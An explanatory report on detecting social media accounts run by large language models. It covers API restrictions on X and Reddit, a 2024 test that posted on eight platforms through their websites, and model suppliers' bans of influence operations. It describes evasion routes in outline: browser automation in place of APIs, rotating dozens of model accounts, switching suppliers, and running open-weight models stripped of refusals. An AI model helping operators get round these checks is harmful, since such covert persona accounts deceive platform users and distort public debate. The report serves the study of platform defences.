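# Detecting social media accounts run by large language models, and the limits of API blocking and self-declared labels

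## What is an LLM-driven account, and what can a platform see of it?

Software has run social media accounts for almost as long as social media has existed. In *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) date the earliest bot account they could identify on Reddit to December 2005, six months after the discussion site opened. Most bots have been simple scripts that, for example, post the weather every morning or answer a typed command with a stock reply. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text in response to a written instruction, called a prompt. An account that runs on an LLM can reply relevantly to a stranger's post in the voice of an invented person, then do the same under another post a minute later.

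Platforms want to identify LLM-driven accounts because they can be used for spam, fraud and political manipulation. Platforms commonly close or limit the official interface through which programs post, watch for traffic that looks mechanical, and ask operators to label automated accounts. Whether any of these measures works against an operator who wants to stay hidden depends largely on what the platform can observe.

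### The account and its neighbours

An LLM-driven account is an account whose posts or actions a large language model chooses, with little or no human review of each one. The operator is the person or organisation that controls the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) gives a clear example, in which a commercial operator ran more than a hundred accounts on X (formerly Twitter) and Facebook for political clients in several countries. The operator used Anthropic's model Claude to decide whether each invented persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post, and to write the comments. Some of these choices, such as likes, produce no text, so analysing an account's writing would not reveal that a model made them.

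In *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) contrast traditional bots, which follow predefined scripts and rules, with models that generate text to suit the context and the reader. A scripted bot can still post on a large scale. Reddit's AutoModerator, which applies rules that each community's moderators configure, has posted over 600 million comments since July 2015. LLM-driven accounts can operate openly. Sun and colleagues recount that around the end of 2020, bots running on GPT-2, an early language model, conversed with one another in Reddit communities that existed for the purpose.

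People who draft posts with AI are harder to classify. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who prompted ChatGPT in Russian for comments that then appeared, mostly in English, on X, Facebook, LinkedIn, Substack and Telegram. On that description, the accounts fall outside the definition because people requested the posts and OpenAI does not report that a model controlled the accounts. The account of someone who writes in a second language and has a chatbot correct her grammar also falls outside it. Her posts may read exactly like those of a fully automatic account, so even a perfect detector of machine-written text could not, by itself, identify LLM-driven accounts.

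*Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes a borderline case called cyborg propaganda, in which real citizens post messages that an AI system drafts and a campaign coordinates. In its most automated form, the system also picks the divisive issue and drafts the directives, with minimal human intervention. A person still sends each post, so these accounts fall just outside the definition, and platforms have the awkward task of telling coordination apart from a citizen's free speech.

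"Cyborg" can also mean an account that a person runs at some times and a program at others, as in *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a review of the literature. Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only, gives some idea of how common these mixed accounts may be. Humans could prompt their agents to post there, and for a time a security hole let humans post directly as any agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Li tried to distinguish autonomous accounts from human-influenced ones by timing alone. The agents' software activates them on a regular cycle, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between each account's posts (their standard deviation divided by their average). Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which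 Li interprets as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1.0, which Li interprets as human-influenced. The other 29.9% fell in between.

A 44-hour shutdown made it possible to check whether irregular posting times indicate human involvement. Operators had to log their agents in again by hand, and accounts with irregular timing came back first, as one would expect if people were attending to them. But software can post at irregular times too, and Li found no association between timing and possible signs of human involvement in the content, such as promotional language. Li concludes that timing and content capture separate dimensions of human involvement, but one of them may instead be a poor measure of it.

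*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) sets a higher bar for autonomy, using the word "swarm" only for several AI agents that maintain identities or roles, act on shared information, adapt to feedback and pursue a common aim with some independence. It classes people who use generative AI to manage several accounts as running an AI-assisted operation. The wide deployment of fully autonomous swarms remains unproven. An LLM-driven account doesn't have to be part of a swarm, since the term also covers a single account run by one model.

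### One reply and its four links

If an operator wants to publish 2,000 replies a day promoting a product and has 200 accounts, each account needs to post only ten, which is not unusual for a person who posts often. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) documented a real network of at least 686 accounts on X that used language models to post more than 130,000 times about US politics and, apparently as camouflage, sport. The accounts posted only replies to real users. On several days the network produced over 1,000 political replies, but 1,000 replies spread evenly over 686 accounts is fewer than two each.

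Each of the 2,000 product replies is produced in four steps, or links. First, the operator's software sends a model a prompt, which might contain a description of the persona, the product and the post to answer, and the model returns the text. If the model runs on the servers of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that company receives the prompt. An open-weight model, whose files anybody can download, can run on the operator's own computers, and then no outside party receives anything. In either case, the social platform sees none of this exchange unless its owner also supplies the model. X's list of the data it processes for security and spam prevention includes log data, cookies, location, contact details, public posts, direct messages and developer data, but not prompts sent to another company's model.

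Linvill and Warren could infer parts of the prompts, and a change of model in June 2024, only because the operator was careless. One reply to a US senator introduced its author as a language model from OpenAI. Later posts included stray notes, such as one saying that the text complied with a request not to mention gambling. Without such leaks, a post doesn't show which prompt or model produced it.

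Second, a control program determines what to do with the text. It selects which post to answer, from which account and when, and it may discard the draft. Ordinary code can do all this, or a model can do part of it, as Claude did in Anthropic's case. The program runs on the operator's side, so a platform can observe its results, such as which posts get replies and when, but not the program itself.

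Third, an access channel carries the action to the platform. One channel is the platform API (application programming interface), the official interface through which programs read from and post to a social platform. Another is the ordinary website or app, which software can operate as a person would (browser automation). The platform begins to see a good deal at this stage. A request through the API comes with credentials that tie it to a registered developer's application, while a request through the website or app comes with a network address, cookies and details of the device. The platform does not see what triggered the request, so it has to infer whether a person or a program pressed "reply".

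Fourth, the platform records the action: the text, the time, the account, the post it replies to and, later, the likes, replies and complaints it receives. The platform sees most at this link, and the record grows with every post. It covers what the account did in public, but not how the account came to do it.

A platform sees an account's requests, devices and posts, but never the prompt or the model. Its own evidence of whether an LLM drives the account is therefore all indirect.

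The chain also contains two interfaces called APIs, usually controlled by different companies. Programs use the model API, in the first link, to send prompts to a company's LLM and receive text. The platform API is in the third link. So "blocking API traffic" can mean that X stops a program from posting through its official interface, which leaves the website open. It can also mean that OpenAI stops a customer from generating the posts, but the customer can still use other models. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) places model suppliers between the "upstream" providers of email and internet access and the "downstream" platforms where the finished posts appear. A supplier may have the prompt without knowing which account will use the answer, while the platform can see the account and the answer but not the prompt.

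### What the evidence consists of

A platform can collect four kinds of signal. The table applies each to the 200 accounts, assuming the operator has not tried to hide.

| Signal | What it consists of | What the 200 accounts might show |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Requests, their rate and timing, network addresses, devices | Many accounts behind a few addresses; replies at even intervals |
| Account | Age, followers, profile, past activity | Recent sign-up dates, few real followers, no posts except replies |
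| Content | Wording, topics, traces of machine-written text | Fluent replies that keep returning to one product |
| Group | Links and similarities between accounts | 200 strangers who discover the same product in the same weeks |

No single row is conclusive. Many people have new accounts and few followers, and a university or mobile network may put thousands of people behind a few IP addresses. The group row can show a pattern that no single account displays. At ten replies a day, each of the 200 accounts might pass for an enthusiastic customer, but it is harder to explain all 200 together.

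Researchers outside the platforms mostly lack the traffic data in the first row. In *TRACE-Bot*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a detector for LLM-driven accounts from public datasets. They used profiles, the sequence of each account's posts, reposts and replies, and the text itself, which they ran through two detectors of AI writing. Their inputs did not include network addresses or device identifiers. Published research therefore covers account, content and group signals better than traffic data, which the platforms hold.

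### Operators who cooperate and operators who do not

X allows accounts that post forecasts or earthquake alerts, requires automated accounts to carry a label and use the platform API, and forbids bots that pose as people. The operator of a weather bot has no reason to hide the automation, since these rules are easy to follow and readers may trust the bot more for its label. The same is true of a moderation bot. The operator of the 200 accounts does have a reason, because the replies are useful only while readers believe they are customers' opinions. Such an operator is non-cooperating, meaning that they hide the automation and ignore requests to register or label it.

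A rule that perfectly detects bots whose operators disclose them may not help detect bots whose operators hide them. If every honest bot on a platform carries a label, the label identifies those bots without error, but the unlabelled accounts are still a mix of people and hidden bots in unknown proportion. A rule that recognises bots by their use of the platform's API has the same limitation if the hidden bots use the website instead.

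Research data can have this bias too. Sun and colleagues assembled 3,389 Reddit bots from two public projects that collect users' "good bot" and "bad bot" votes, keeping only accounts with at least ten votes. They acknowledge that covert bots may delete their accounts before receiving that many, so the collection mainly represents long-lived, active and benevolent bots. It is a good source on what helpful bots do, and a detector trained on it would recognise bots like AutoModerator very well, but there is no reason to expect it to recognise an account posing as a customer.

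### Measuring a detector

Four measures describe how well a detector sorts accounts. Recall is the share of LLM-driven accounts that it flags, so a detector that catches 180 out of 200 has a recall of 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of human-run accounts that it wrongly flags, which is 1% if it flags 10,000 out of a million. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are LLM-driven. In this example it is 180 out of 10,180, or less than 2%. AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that the detector scores a random LLM-driven account above a random human-run one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

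Many studies instead report accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. Wang and colleagues reached 98.46% and 97.50% on two public datasets of LLM-driven accounts, one of which they describe as balanced with verified human accounts. Those results are strong for that mix of accounts, but accuracy depends heavily on the proportion that are LLM-driven. In the example of 200 LLM-driven accounts among a million people, a detector that never flagged anybody would be right 99.98% of the time.

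## What does blocking API traffic stop?

Every request to a platform's API comes from a program, and the platform knows who registered that program. The platform therefore needs no detector to find this traffic, which makes closing or limiting the API the simplest of the common measures to carry out. But programs can still use the website and app when the API is closed.

### How an API identifies a program

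A developer has to register before a program can use a platform's API. *Reddit*, an assessment of access to Reddit's data by the Brazilian research laboratory NetLab UFRJ, describes the usual arrangement. The developer creates an account and waits for approval. After approval, each request carries a client ID, which identifies the application; a client secret, which works like a password; and a user agent, which describes the software briefly.

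A program that acts for other people's accounts needs their permission as well. When an account holder agrees, the platform issues a token, a string of characters that the program attaches to its requests. A token can carry narrow permissions. X's *変更履歴*, the Japanese edition of its developer changelog, lists, for example, permission to read whom an account follows.

With these identifiers, a platform can count requests by developer, application and account, set a quota for each, and disable any of them. Suppose the operator from the last section sends 2,000 product replies a day from 200 accounts through one registered application. The replies appear to readers to come from 200 different people, but the requests all carry the same client ID, so X can stop them by revoking it. The operator could register more applications, but X forbids duplicate apps for a single purpose, and each registration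 adds to X's records. X's *Automation rules* also allow it to slow, suspend or end a developer's access for breaking its policies.

Outsiders could see part of this record until December 2022, when Twitter removed the "source" field from posts collected through its API. The field named the application each post was sent from, and *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) relied on it to identify advertisements.

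A client ID shows which application sent a post, not how the text was written. Platformer's *Reddit goes dark* recounts that developers had always been free to build both bots and alternative apps on Reddit's API. A comment that a person typed on a phone could therefore reach Reddit through the same API as a bot's, so a platform that closes its API blocks some people as well as bots.

### From open access to approval

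Twitter (now X) introduced paid tiers for API access on 9 February 2023. Before then, anyone could collect up to two million recent posts a month for free. Under the new tiers, $200 a month bought 15,000, according to *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy*. Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk, the company's owner, said paid access was necessary to end automated spam. But a quota on reading posts mainly restricts people who collect them in bulk, since an account that replies to ten posts a day doesn't need to read many.

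Reddit announced charges for API access in April 2023 because it wanted to stop large technology companies from taking its users' conversations to train chatbots. Some third-party apps also had to pay, and in June thousands of forums closed in protest. Moderators' tools and bots kept their free access, according to the Associated Press's *Reddit is grappling with a user protest* (2023).

The later closures dealt more directly with posting. In August 2025 X removed liking and following from the free tier of its API, citing abuse and inauthentic engagement, but did not change the paid tiers. In November 2025 Reddit ended self-service API keys under its Responsible Builder Policy, and it must now approve every application for a key. Molehill, a blog that earns commission on automation tools, reported that many automated workflows broke as a result.

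Postpone (2025), a company that sells software for scheduling posts, reported that Reddit ended its API access on 30 November 2025, although Reddit's security team had approved the product in 2021 and again in 2023. Reddit said it wanted to prioritise organic posting over third-party automation. Postpone's customers can still write and schedule posts in the software, which can also draft the text with an AI tool and choose when to post. But a person now has to submit each post. When one is due, the customer gets a notification, opens Reddit's own app and presses "submit", which takes about 20 seconds.

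Postpone also compared over 100,000 posts from 2025. It found that posts its customers submitted by hand got about twice as many upvotes as those it sent through the API, and that Reddit flagged the manual posts as spam an eighth as often. Postpone takes this as evidence that Reddit's systems treated API posts as automation even when Reddit had authorised them. That may be right, but customers chose which posts to submit by hand and may have taken more care with those. Postpone also had a reason to tell customers that manual posting was better, because it was about to become their only option.

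X's next closure targeted the motive for spam. On 15 January 2026 its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that X would no longer allow apps that reward users for posting, and that it had revoked their API access. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog (2026) reported that most of these "InfoFi" projects came from that industry. According to Social Media Today, their members could earn tokens and perks by amplifying a project's messages. Bier blamed the apps for a "tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam". To pay for posts, the apps had to find out who had posted what, and presumably they used the API to do so. If so, the measure could also discourage spam that people or programs posted through the website, because nobody would be paying for it any more.

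Since 23 February 2026, X has allowed a program to reply through its API only if the author of the original post has mentioned the replying account or quoted one of its posts. For example, a weather bot may answer someone who mentions it and asks whether it will rain, but X rejects the bot's reply if that person complains about the rain without mentioning the bot or quoting its posts. X described the change as a response to spam generated by LLMs, and also placed further limits on mentioning and quoting other users.

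The rule covers the self-serve plans (Free, Basic, Pro and pay-per-use), which developers can use without negotiating a contract. Cubbins, a technology reporter, noted that Enterprise customers and "Public Utility" apps are exempt, and that automated posts that are not replies may continue as before. Roboin's *X cracks down on engagement-farming AI slop with API reply limits* reports that X encouraged developers who need to reply uninvited, for example in moderation or large-scale customer service, to consider an Enterprise plan.

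X also has written rules on automated replies. A bot may reply once per interaction, and only after the user has engaged with it. AI-generated replies also need X's prior approval. A developer can ignore these rules until somebody notices, but under the February restriction the API rejects the request. All 2,000 product replies would fail because none of the strangers they answer has mentioned or quoted the accounts.

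In April 2026 X removed likes, follows and quote posts from every self-serve API plan, and X's *Create or Edit Post* confirms that quoting through the API now requires an Enterprise plan. X also changed its prices to 1.5 cents for an ordinary post, 20 cents for a post with a link, and one cent for a reply to someone who has summoned the account. At those rates 2,000 ordinary posts a day cost $30 and 2,000 posts with links cost $400, so the charges mainly burden accounts that spread links.

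X still allows some automated conversation. In August 2026 it opened an API that lets brands build their own chatbot accounts to answer customers (Hutchinson, 2026, *X launches API for business chatbot accounts*). The company seems to distinguish between invited automation by known businesses and uninvited automation by everyone else, which is sensible for traffic that passes through the API.

### Posting without the API: the Notre Dame test

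A test in summer 2024 shows why an API restriction may not stop an operator who ignores the rules. In *Social Media Bot Policies*, Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues (2024) tried to run a bot on eight platforms without using any platform's API. They avoided the APIs because platforms monitor and rate-limit API use, and they wanted to imitate an operator with bad intentions.

The researchers created the accounts by hand. Their program then logged in through each platform's website, filled in the new-post form and submitted it, as a person would. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the leading models at the time, supplied the text, which was always the single word "test", and OpenAI's DALL·E 3 supplied images. The team checked biweekly from 10 June to 31 July 2024 to see whether a platform had flagged or removed anything.

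| Platform | Rule or obstacle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| X | Ban on automation outside the API | Published; no action |
| Reddit | None that applied; the post went to a forum the team had created | Published |
| Mastodon | Bots must identify themselves and users must disclose generative AI | Published without either disclosure; no action |
| LinkedIn | Ban on bots; email check and questions about work or study | Published at the first attempt |
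| TikTok | Repeated CAPTCHAs; realistic AI content needs a label | Unlabelled video published; no action |
| Facebook | Three suspensions as a fake account | Published at the fourth attempt; no further action |
| Instagram | Three suspensions | Published from the fourth account; no further action |
| Threads | Access lost with the three Instagram accounts; one phone check | Published from the fourth account; no further action |

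A benign post thus appeared on all eight platforms, and Radivojevic and colleagues conclude that they all failed to detect and prevent the bots. That is too harsh on Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, because its systems caught the bot three times on Facebook and three times on Instagram before a post survived. Four attempts are far too few to estimate a detection rate, and the team suspected that its own repeated logins during testing, and perhaps the accounts' empty profiles, had led to the bot's detection. If an operator did lose three accounts in every four, it would need 800 registrations to get 200 working accounts.

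The test made the bot hard to catch in some ways. People created the accounts, so it did not measure how well sign-up checks stop automated registration. For ethical and legal reasons, the researchers could not like, share or reply to anything, so strangers had no reason to report the bot. They posted nothing harmful that a moderator might have noticed, and on Reddit the bot broke no rules. Nobody can tell whether a model wrote the word "test", so the experiment could not show whether any platform recognises AI-written text.

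The experiment does show that a program could publish on all eight platforms without using an API. Reddit's and X's later closures would not have blocked that route, because they apply to the API. The platforms may have improved their website checks since 2024, so the same bot might fare worse today.

### Automated replies on X after the February rule

Bier called X's campaign "Operation Kill the bots" and described the February rule as its first step, to "close the front door". Five months later, the automated replies had not stopped. On 25 July, The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) reported Bier's announcement that X had removed 42,000 accounts that were automating replies with chatbots. He objected in particular to "using AI to programmatically engage with users without a human in the loop", which is close to the definition of an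 LLM-driven account.

Bier kept posting about the campaign for about a day, and Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* collected his remarks. He wrote that most of the 42,000 accounts had been posting commentary on artificial intelligence that was meant to sound expert. Their operators hoped to build an audience and then attract paid promotion from AI companies. He said 99.99% of spam on X had an economic motive, but didn't explain how X had calculated that figure.

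Bier also described a spammer who had changed method 40 times in six months, each time after X had blocked the previous one. He said X now responds within 12 to 18 hours, whereas under the old Twitter such a problem would have lasted for months. If each of the 40 methods had worked for 12 to 18 hours, the spammer would have been active for 20 to 30 days out of roughly 180, a substantial improvement on uninterrupted spam. But Bier did not say whether X had responded that quickly throughout the six months, or whether the response time is counted from a method's first use or from its discovery.

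One of the blocked methods involved Grok, the AI model that X offers its users. A user remarked that many spammers had recently been using some kind of Grok reply, and Bier answered that X had blocked "the Grok one" the day before. He did not explain how the method had worked. X was unusually well placed to act because it controlled both Grok and the platform where the replies appeared.

The sweep shows that automated chatbot replies persisted on a large scale after the February rule. It does not show that their operators had moved to the website, though that is plausible. X did not disclose which access channel the 42,000 accounts used. Some may have posted through exempt Enterprise access, and others may have done most of their posting before February, with X noticing them only later. Nobody outside X can tell from the number of removals how many such accounts it missed. X also did not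 publish the volume of automated replies before and after the rule, so the rule could have cut them by nine-tenths or hardly at all.

### What has anyone measured?

The closest thing to an independent measurement concerns the earlier change, the introduction of paid API access in 2023. Musk had promised to "defeat the spam bots or die trying", and in *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) examined whether inauthentic activity fell after he bought the platform on 27 October 2022. They collected English-language posts containing one of three common words. After adjusting for changes in sampling, they had about 4.7 million posts from 3.1 million accounts.

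Hickey and colleagues looked for accounts that behaved too similarly to be independent, using three signs: the same series of at least three hashtags, unusually similar sets of reposts, and activity in the same half-hour periods. Each method found roughly 4,000 accounts, whose daily posting did not change significantly after the purchase. The researchers also used Botometer, which scores how bot-like an account is from 0 to 5. A random sample of 100 accounts from after the purchase scored significantly higher than 100 from before it. When they sampled by posts instead, which gives more weight to accounts that post more often, the difference was not significant. They conclude that inauthentic activity did not fall and may have risen.

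This is some evidence against the idea that charging for the API would remove the bots, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the charges. The data end on 9 June 2023, only four months after the paid tiers began. The study compares the periods before and after the purchase, so the later period includes months of both free and paid access. Much of the trust and safety staff also left the company during that period, which could have let in more bots while the charges kept others out. The study draws no causal conclusions.

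Their methods are also suited to detecting an older kind of bot. Many of the accounts that shared hashtags posted nearly identical messages about football betting, whereas an LLM can word every post differently. The activity measure wrongly flagged the official account of the US National Basketball Association, so similar timing alone does not show that an account is inauthentic.

A study that ends in June 2023 cannot show what the closures of 2025 and 2026 achieved. X has the data to measure the effect of the February rule. It could compare the number of replies it judges automated in the weeks before and after 23 February, counting each access channel separately. If automated replies fell on the API without rising on the website, the rule would have driven operators away, whereas an equal rise on the website would mean that they had only moved there.

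### What blocking gains, and who pays for it

Even without that measurement, there is a good case for restricting the API, because it was the cheapest route for spam. In X's pay-per-use trial of October 2025, a post cost one cent, so the 2,000 product replies would have cost $20 a day, and a simple script could have sent them all. An operator who automates the website instead has to keep 200 accounts logged in and repair the software whenever the page layout changes. If the operator paid people to submit the replies by hand, the work would take about eleven hours a day, at Postpone's estimate of 20 seconds per reply.

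Higher costs matter most to operators who want to make money. If Bier is right that nearly all spam on X is commercial, many spammers earn little from each reply and may give up when replies become more expensive. Yet the spammer with the 40 methods was presumably after money too, and carried on. A government-backed campaign with a political aim is less likely to give up. Radivojevic and colleagues thought the extra effort was small because anyone with simple coding skills could deploy a bot like theirs, and an operator could set up around a hundred accounts by hand in a few hours. Their own suspensions suggest that this is optimistic for Meta's platforms, but X did nothing to stop their bot.

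X also caps how much an account can do on the website. According to Social Media Today, users who don't pay are limited to 50 posts and 200 replies a day. These limits would restrain a single very busy bot, but 200 accounts could still send 40,000 replies a day, twenty times what the operator in the example needs.

Blocking also makes API traffic more trustworthy and gives X a simpler reason to suspend accounts that automate the website. If legitimate bots all use the API, then software that operates the website is breaking the rules whatever it posts. X can permanently suspend the account for that alone, without deciding whether a reply is spam or whether a model wrote it. But X first has to recognise that a program is operating the account, which is harder once the operator moves from the API to the website. Every reply posted through the API carries a client ID. On the website, X has to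 rely on less direct evidence, such as device and touch signals, so traffic there may become less trustworthy.

Whether that exchange is worthwhile for the platform depends on how many operators give up and how many move. The platform benefits more if most are casual spammers with a script than if most are persistent businesses. No published figures show the proportion of each.

The harm to honest users is easier to see. Ordinal, which makes a tool for publishing posts, had to tell its customers that they could no longer use it to comment on other people's posts unless the author had tagged or quoted them. Businesses like this are identifiable, use an official product, and comply with the restriction. A developer who also obeys the ban on browser automation has no other way to automate these comments, so the restriction stops them completely but only partly limits operators who ignore the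 ban. The exemption for Public Utility apps reduces the harm, as does Enterprise access for companies that can pay for it.

Researchers have lost more, because a million posts a month, which academics used to get free, now cost $5,000, according to *Social Media Bot Detection Research*. Without current data, it adds, they cannot reliably verify that a bot detector still works. *Social Bots* (2023) notes that every detection method needs platform data to assess an account, and that the end of free access led many projects to stop or pause, including studies of spammers and bots. Changes unrelated to bots can do similar damage. In 2019 Twitter switched off a location field for privacy reasons, and detectors lost a feature they had relied on. Hickey and colleagues lost API access partway through the study described above, and their samples shrank from 25 minutes of posts a day to five.

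*Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) tested whether people who followed sources of misinformation could be persuaded to follow health accounts, including that of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. X's API no longer supplied lists of followers, so the research team tried to get the data from the website. They planned to follow all 20,000 participants and watch for changes on a page that shows which of the people a user follows also follow a given account. X allowed only 400 new follows a day, blocked further follows at 5,000 until more people followed back, and froze several of the team's accounts. The researchers note that the old API would have provided the same information in one simple, free request.

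## Can the companies that supply the models cut these accounts off?

An operator who switches from the platform's API to its website still needs a model to write the replies. If a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google supplies the model, it can close the operator's account, which cuts off the text regardless of how the operator posts it. OpenAI has published reports on such bans since 2024, and Anthropic since 2025. These reports are among the best public evidence of how these operations work, and they describe several operators who returned after being banned.

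### The view from the model API

In the example of 2,000 product replies from 200 accounts, X sees 200 apparent customers and has to work out that they belong together. Unless the operator spreads the work over many supplier accounts, the supplier sees all 2,000 daily prompts coming from one customer. Each prompt describes one of 200 invented people, and all of them mention the same product. The supplier also has the operator's sign-up and payment details and the network addresses they connect from.

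Model suppliers can read users' prompts, which sometimes reveal things about an operation that a social media platform could not learn from its posts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user in Kenya who asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets that would look like spontaneous grassroots comment. Iranian users registered with foreign phone numbers and connected through VPNs, which replace a user's network address with another, but named their institutions and job titles in conversation. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group in China that used ChatGPT to polish internal reports on keeping Facebook accounts active and asked it for code to automate logins on several platforms.

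A supplier usually loses track of the text after delivering it. Anthropic acknowledges that it can no longer see an operation once it goes live, and that it then depends on public reporting, open-source research and data from other companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, who had ChatGPT write seven tweets from one prompt. OpenAI found six of them on six X accounts, none with a declared connection to Rybar, but could not confirm how they got there. One person may have controlled all six accounts, or six people may have posted text that somebody sent them.

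The supplier often can't tell whether anyone read a draft before it was posted, because a request for 50 tweets looks the same either way. It learns more when the operator also asks the model to choose actions or to build the software that runs the accounts. Even then, the operation may combine automation with human review. Anthropic found an Iranian opposition network whose AI agent produced content without a user directing each session, while a committee approved material for publication.

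### What led to the bans, and how far the accounts had reached

The clearest example of LLM-driven accounts in these reports is still the 2025 commercial service that used Claude to choose the actions of more than a hundred personas. Anthropic found it with classifiers, which check prompts and answers for signs of misuse, and with tools that summarise many conversations to help investigators spot patterns. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but Anthropic doesn't say how many responded. No post went viral, and the operator seems to have preferred steady promotion of moderate political views. Anthropic's ban ended the operator's access to Claude but could not remove the personas from X and Facebook, where they could have continued with another model.

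Some of the operations that the two companies reported in 2026 were much larger. Both companies describe reach using the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six.

| Operation | What it produced | What led to discovery | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency, audiences on six continents (Anthropic) | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites; 70 matching X accounts and over 250 more that commented | Anthropic's continuing investigations | Little observable engagement; Category Two |
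| Istanbul technology company, mainly targeting Malaysia (Anthropic) | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news outlet | Anthropic's internal detection | No evidence of spread to real communities; Category Two |
| One person in Bangladesh (Anthropic) | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, intended for video | Anthropic's internal investigations | Matching videos on three platforms; Category Three |
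| One person in Kenya (Anthropic) | Political tweets in batches of 50 | A tip from OpenAI | No real audience found; Category One |
| Russian operation in Africa, "No Bell" (OpenAI) | Articles, and posts for Facebook Pages posing as African news outlets | A lead from Meta | About 3,000 followers on one Page; news sites ran some articles; low Category Four |

Two of the five investigations began with information from another company, so a supplier's own monitoring does not find everything. Operators who hide their purpose are presumably harder to find. The Kenyan user ran the same workflow for retail brands, and a marketing agency that asks for 50 positive tweets about a supermarket is an ordinary customer. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable or novel, so they are a poor guide to how many operators go unnoticed.

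Most of the operations had small audiences, though Anthropic points out that it sometimes interrupts an operation before it can build one. The Rybar tweets suggest that reach also depends on how many followers an account already has. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views, on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least-viewed had 57, on an account with 827. Because all the tweets came from one prompt, OpenAI infers that follower counts probably mattered more than AI authorship. Six tweets are a small sample, but the inference makes sense, since a model's ability to write replies in seconds doesn't give an account followers.

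The main exception to the pattern of small audiences came in October 2026, when OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation with a front think tank in Latin America and an Iranian one with invented journalists. OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the think tank's output appeared to be original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. The think tank's reach is therefore weak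 evidence of what LLM-driven accounts can achieve.

### After the ban

A supplier's ban does the most damage when the social media platform acts too. In the "No Bell" case, OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account and Meta removed the Facebook Pages, so the operator lost both a source of text and a place to publish it. If only the supplier acts, the operator keeps the social media accounts and can try to get access to a model again.

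Banned operators can return to the same supplier. The person in Bangladesh had already rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection. Anthropic expected further attempts after the ban, so it built detectors for the operation's habits, which may still work when the name and email address change. OpenAI's tip about Kenya concerned repeat offending on its own service, and Anthropic then found the activity on Claude as well. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also reported that a probable Russian influence operation had returned after OpenAI disrupted it.

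Operators can also change suppliers, or use several from the start. The "No Bell" user asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use with Google's Gemini. Moving a text operation to another supplier should be fairly easy, because a persona description is ordinary prose that any capable model can follow. The reply network that Linvill and Warren documented also changed models.

A model's refusal may not stop a campaign. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI then found the campaign's hashtag on a small number of posts across several sites, which had attracted almost no attention.

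The same user's reports described a much wider effort. One unit claimed to have made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, with fewer than 150 of those posts (0.3%) receiving more than 300 shares or comments. According to the reports, teams in the user's province had also experimented with two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on their own machines. OpenAI could not verify this claim. If it is true, the teams had a source of text that no American company could cut off.

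### Models that no supplier watches

The evidence is stronger for CopyCop, a Russian influence network that set up more than 300 websites in 2025, most of them posing as local news outlets. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, by the security company Recorded Future, concludes that the network very likely runs its own models instead of paying a Western supplier. Recorded Future identifies the probable models as versions of Meta's Llama 3 altered so that they no longer refuse requests. It also cites reports by the Washington Post and the US Treasury that Russian military intelligence helped pay for the servers.

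Several clues support this conclusion. One of the sites published an article that still contained a note from the model giving its knowledge cutoff as January 2023, which roughly fits the Llama 3 family. Recorded Future found a login page for a chat interface on infrastructure linked to John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow who very likely operates the sites. Dougan also showed a French television crew a script that called software for running models locally. He had publicly complained that Western models were biased against the Russian view.

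CopyCop's material regularly gets high engagement from real users, according to Recorded Future. But sympathetic influencers spread it, and the most successful items include faked videos as well as text. CopyCop mainly runs websites and rarely gives them social media accounts. Its example therefore shows that an operation can supply its own text at scale, but not that it can run convincing accounts with a home-made system.

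Independence from the suppliers lowered the quality of the output. Recorded Future found several articles with leftover notes from the model, and signs that the operators struggled to get output in the format they wanted. Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's refusals can also make it worse at following instructions. But the models were probably small, with about eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). By late 2026 the best open-weight models were only some months behind the leading commercial ones. The largest need expensive hardware, but smaller ones can write two sentences praising a product.

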